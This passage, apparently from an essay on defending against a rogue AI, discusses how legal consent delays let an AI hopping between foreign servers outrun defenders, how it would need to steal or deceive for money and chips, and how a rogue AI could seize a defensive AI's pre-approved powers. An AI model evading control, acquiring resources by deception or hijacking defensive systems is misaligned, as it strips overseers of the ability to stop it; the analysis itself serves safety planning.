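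The law slows the defenders further. A company can shut down its own servers at once, but if the rogue AI is running on a stranger's server in another country, the defenders normally need the owner's consent, a court order or help from that country's police. If permission took 24 hours and the AI moved every two hours, the defenders would be too late every time, even if they found each new server immediately.

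However, the law also gives the defenders powers that a rogue AI would have to steal or obtain by deception. They can openly ask a bank to freeze an account, a data center to cut the power or a manufacturer to stop delivering chips. They can also tell the public what they have found. These powers are most useful when the rogue AI needs money and equipment for a long time, and nearly useless if it can finish its attack in a few hours.

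Governments could approve certain responses in advance so that AI defenders could use them within minutes. This raises the problem of trust that Byrnes described. A defensive AI with authority to disable other people's computers could disable the wrong ones, and a rogue AI that took control of it would have that authority too. The risk is smaller if the response is easy to reverse. Disconnecting a server for an hour does much less lasting harm than erasing it, so a government could reasonably let an AI disconnect servers on its own but require a person to approve erasing them.
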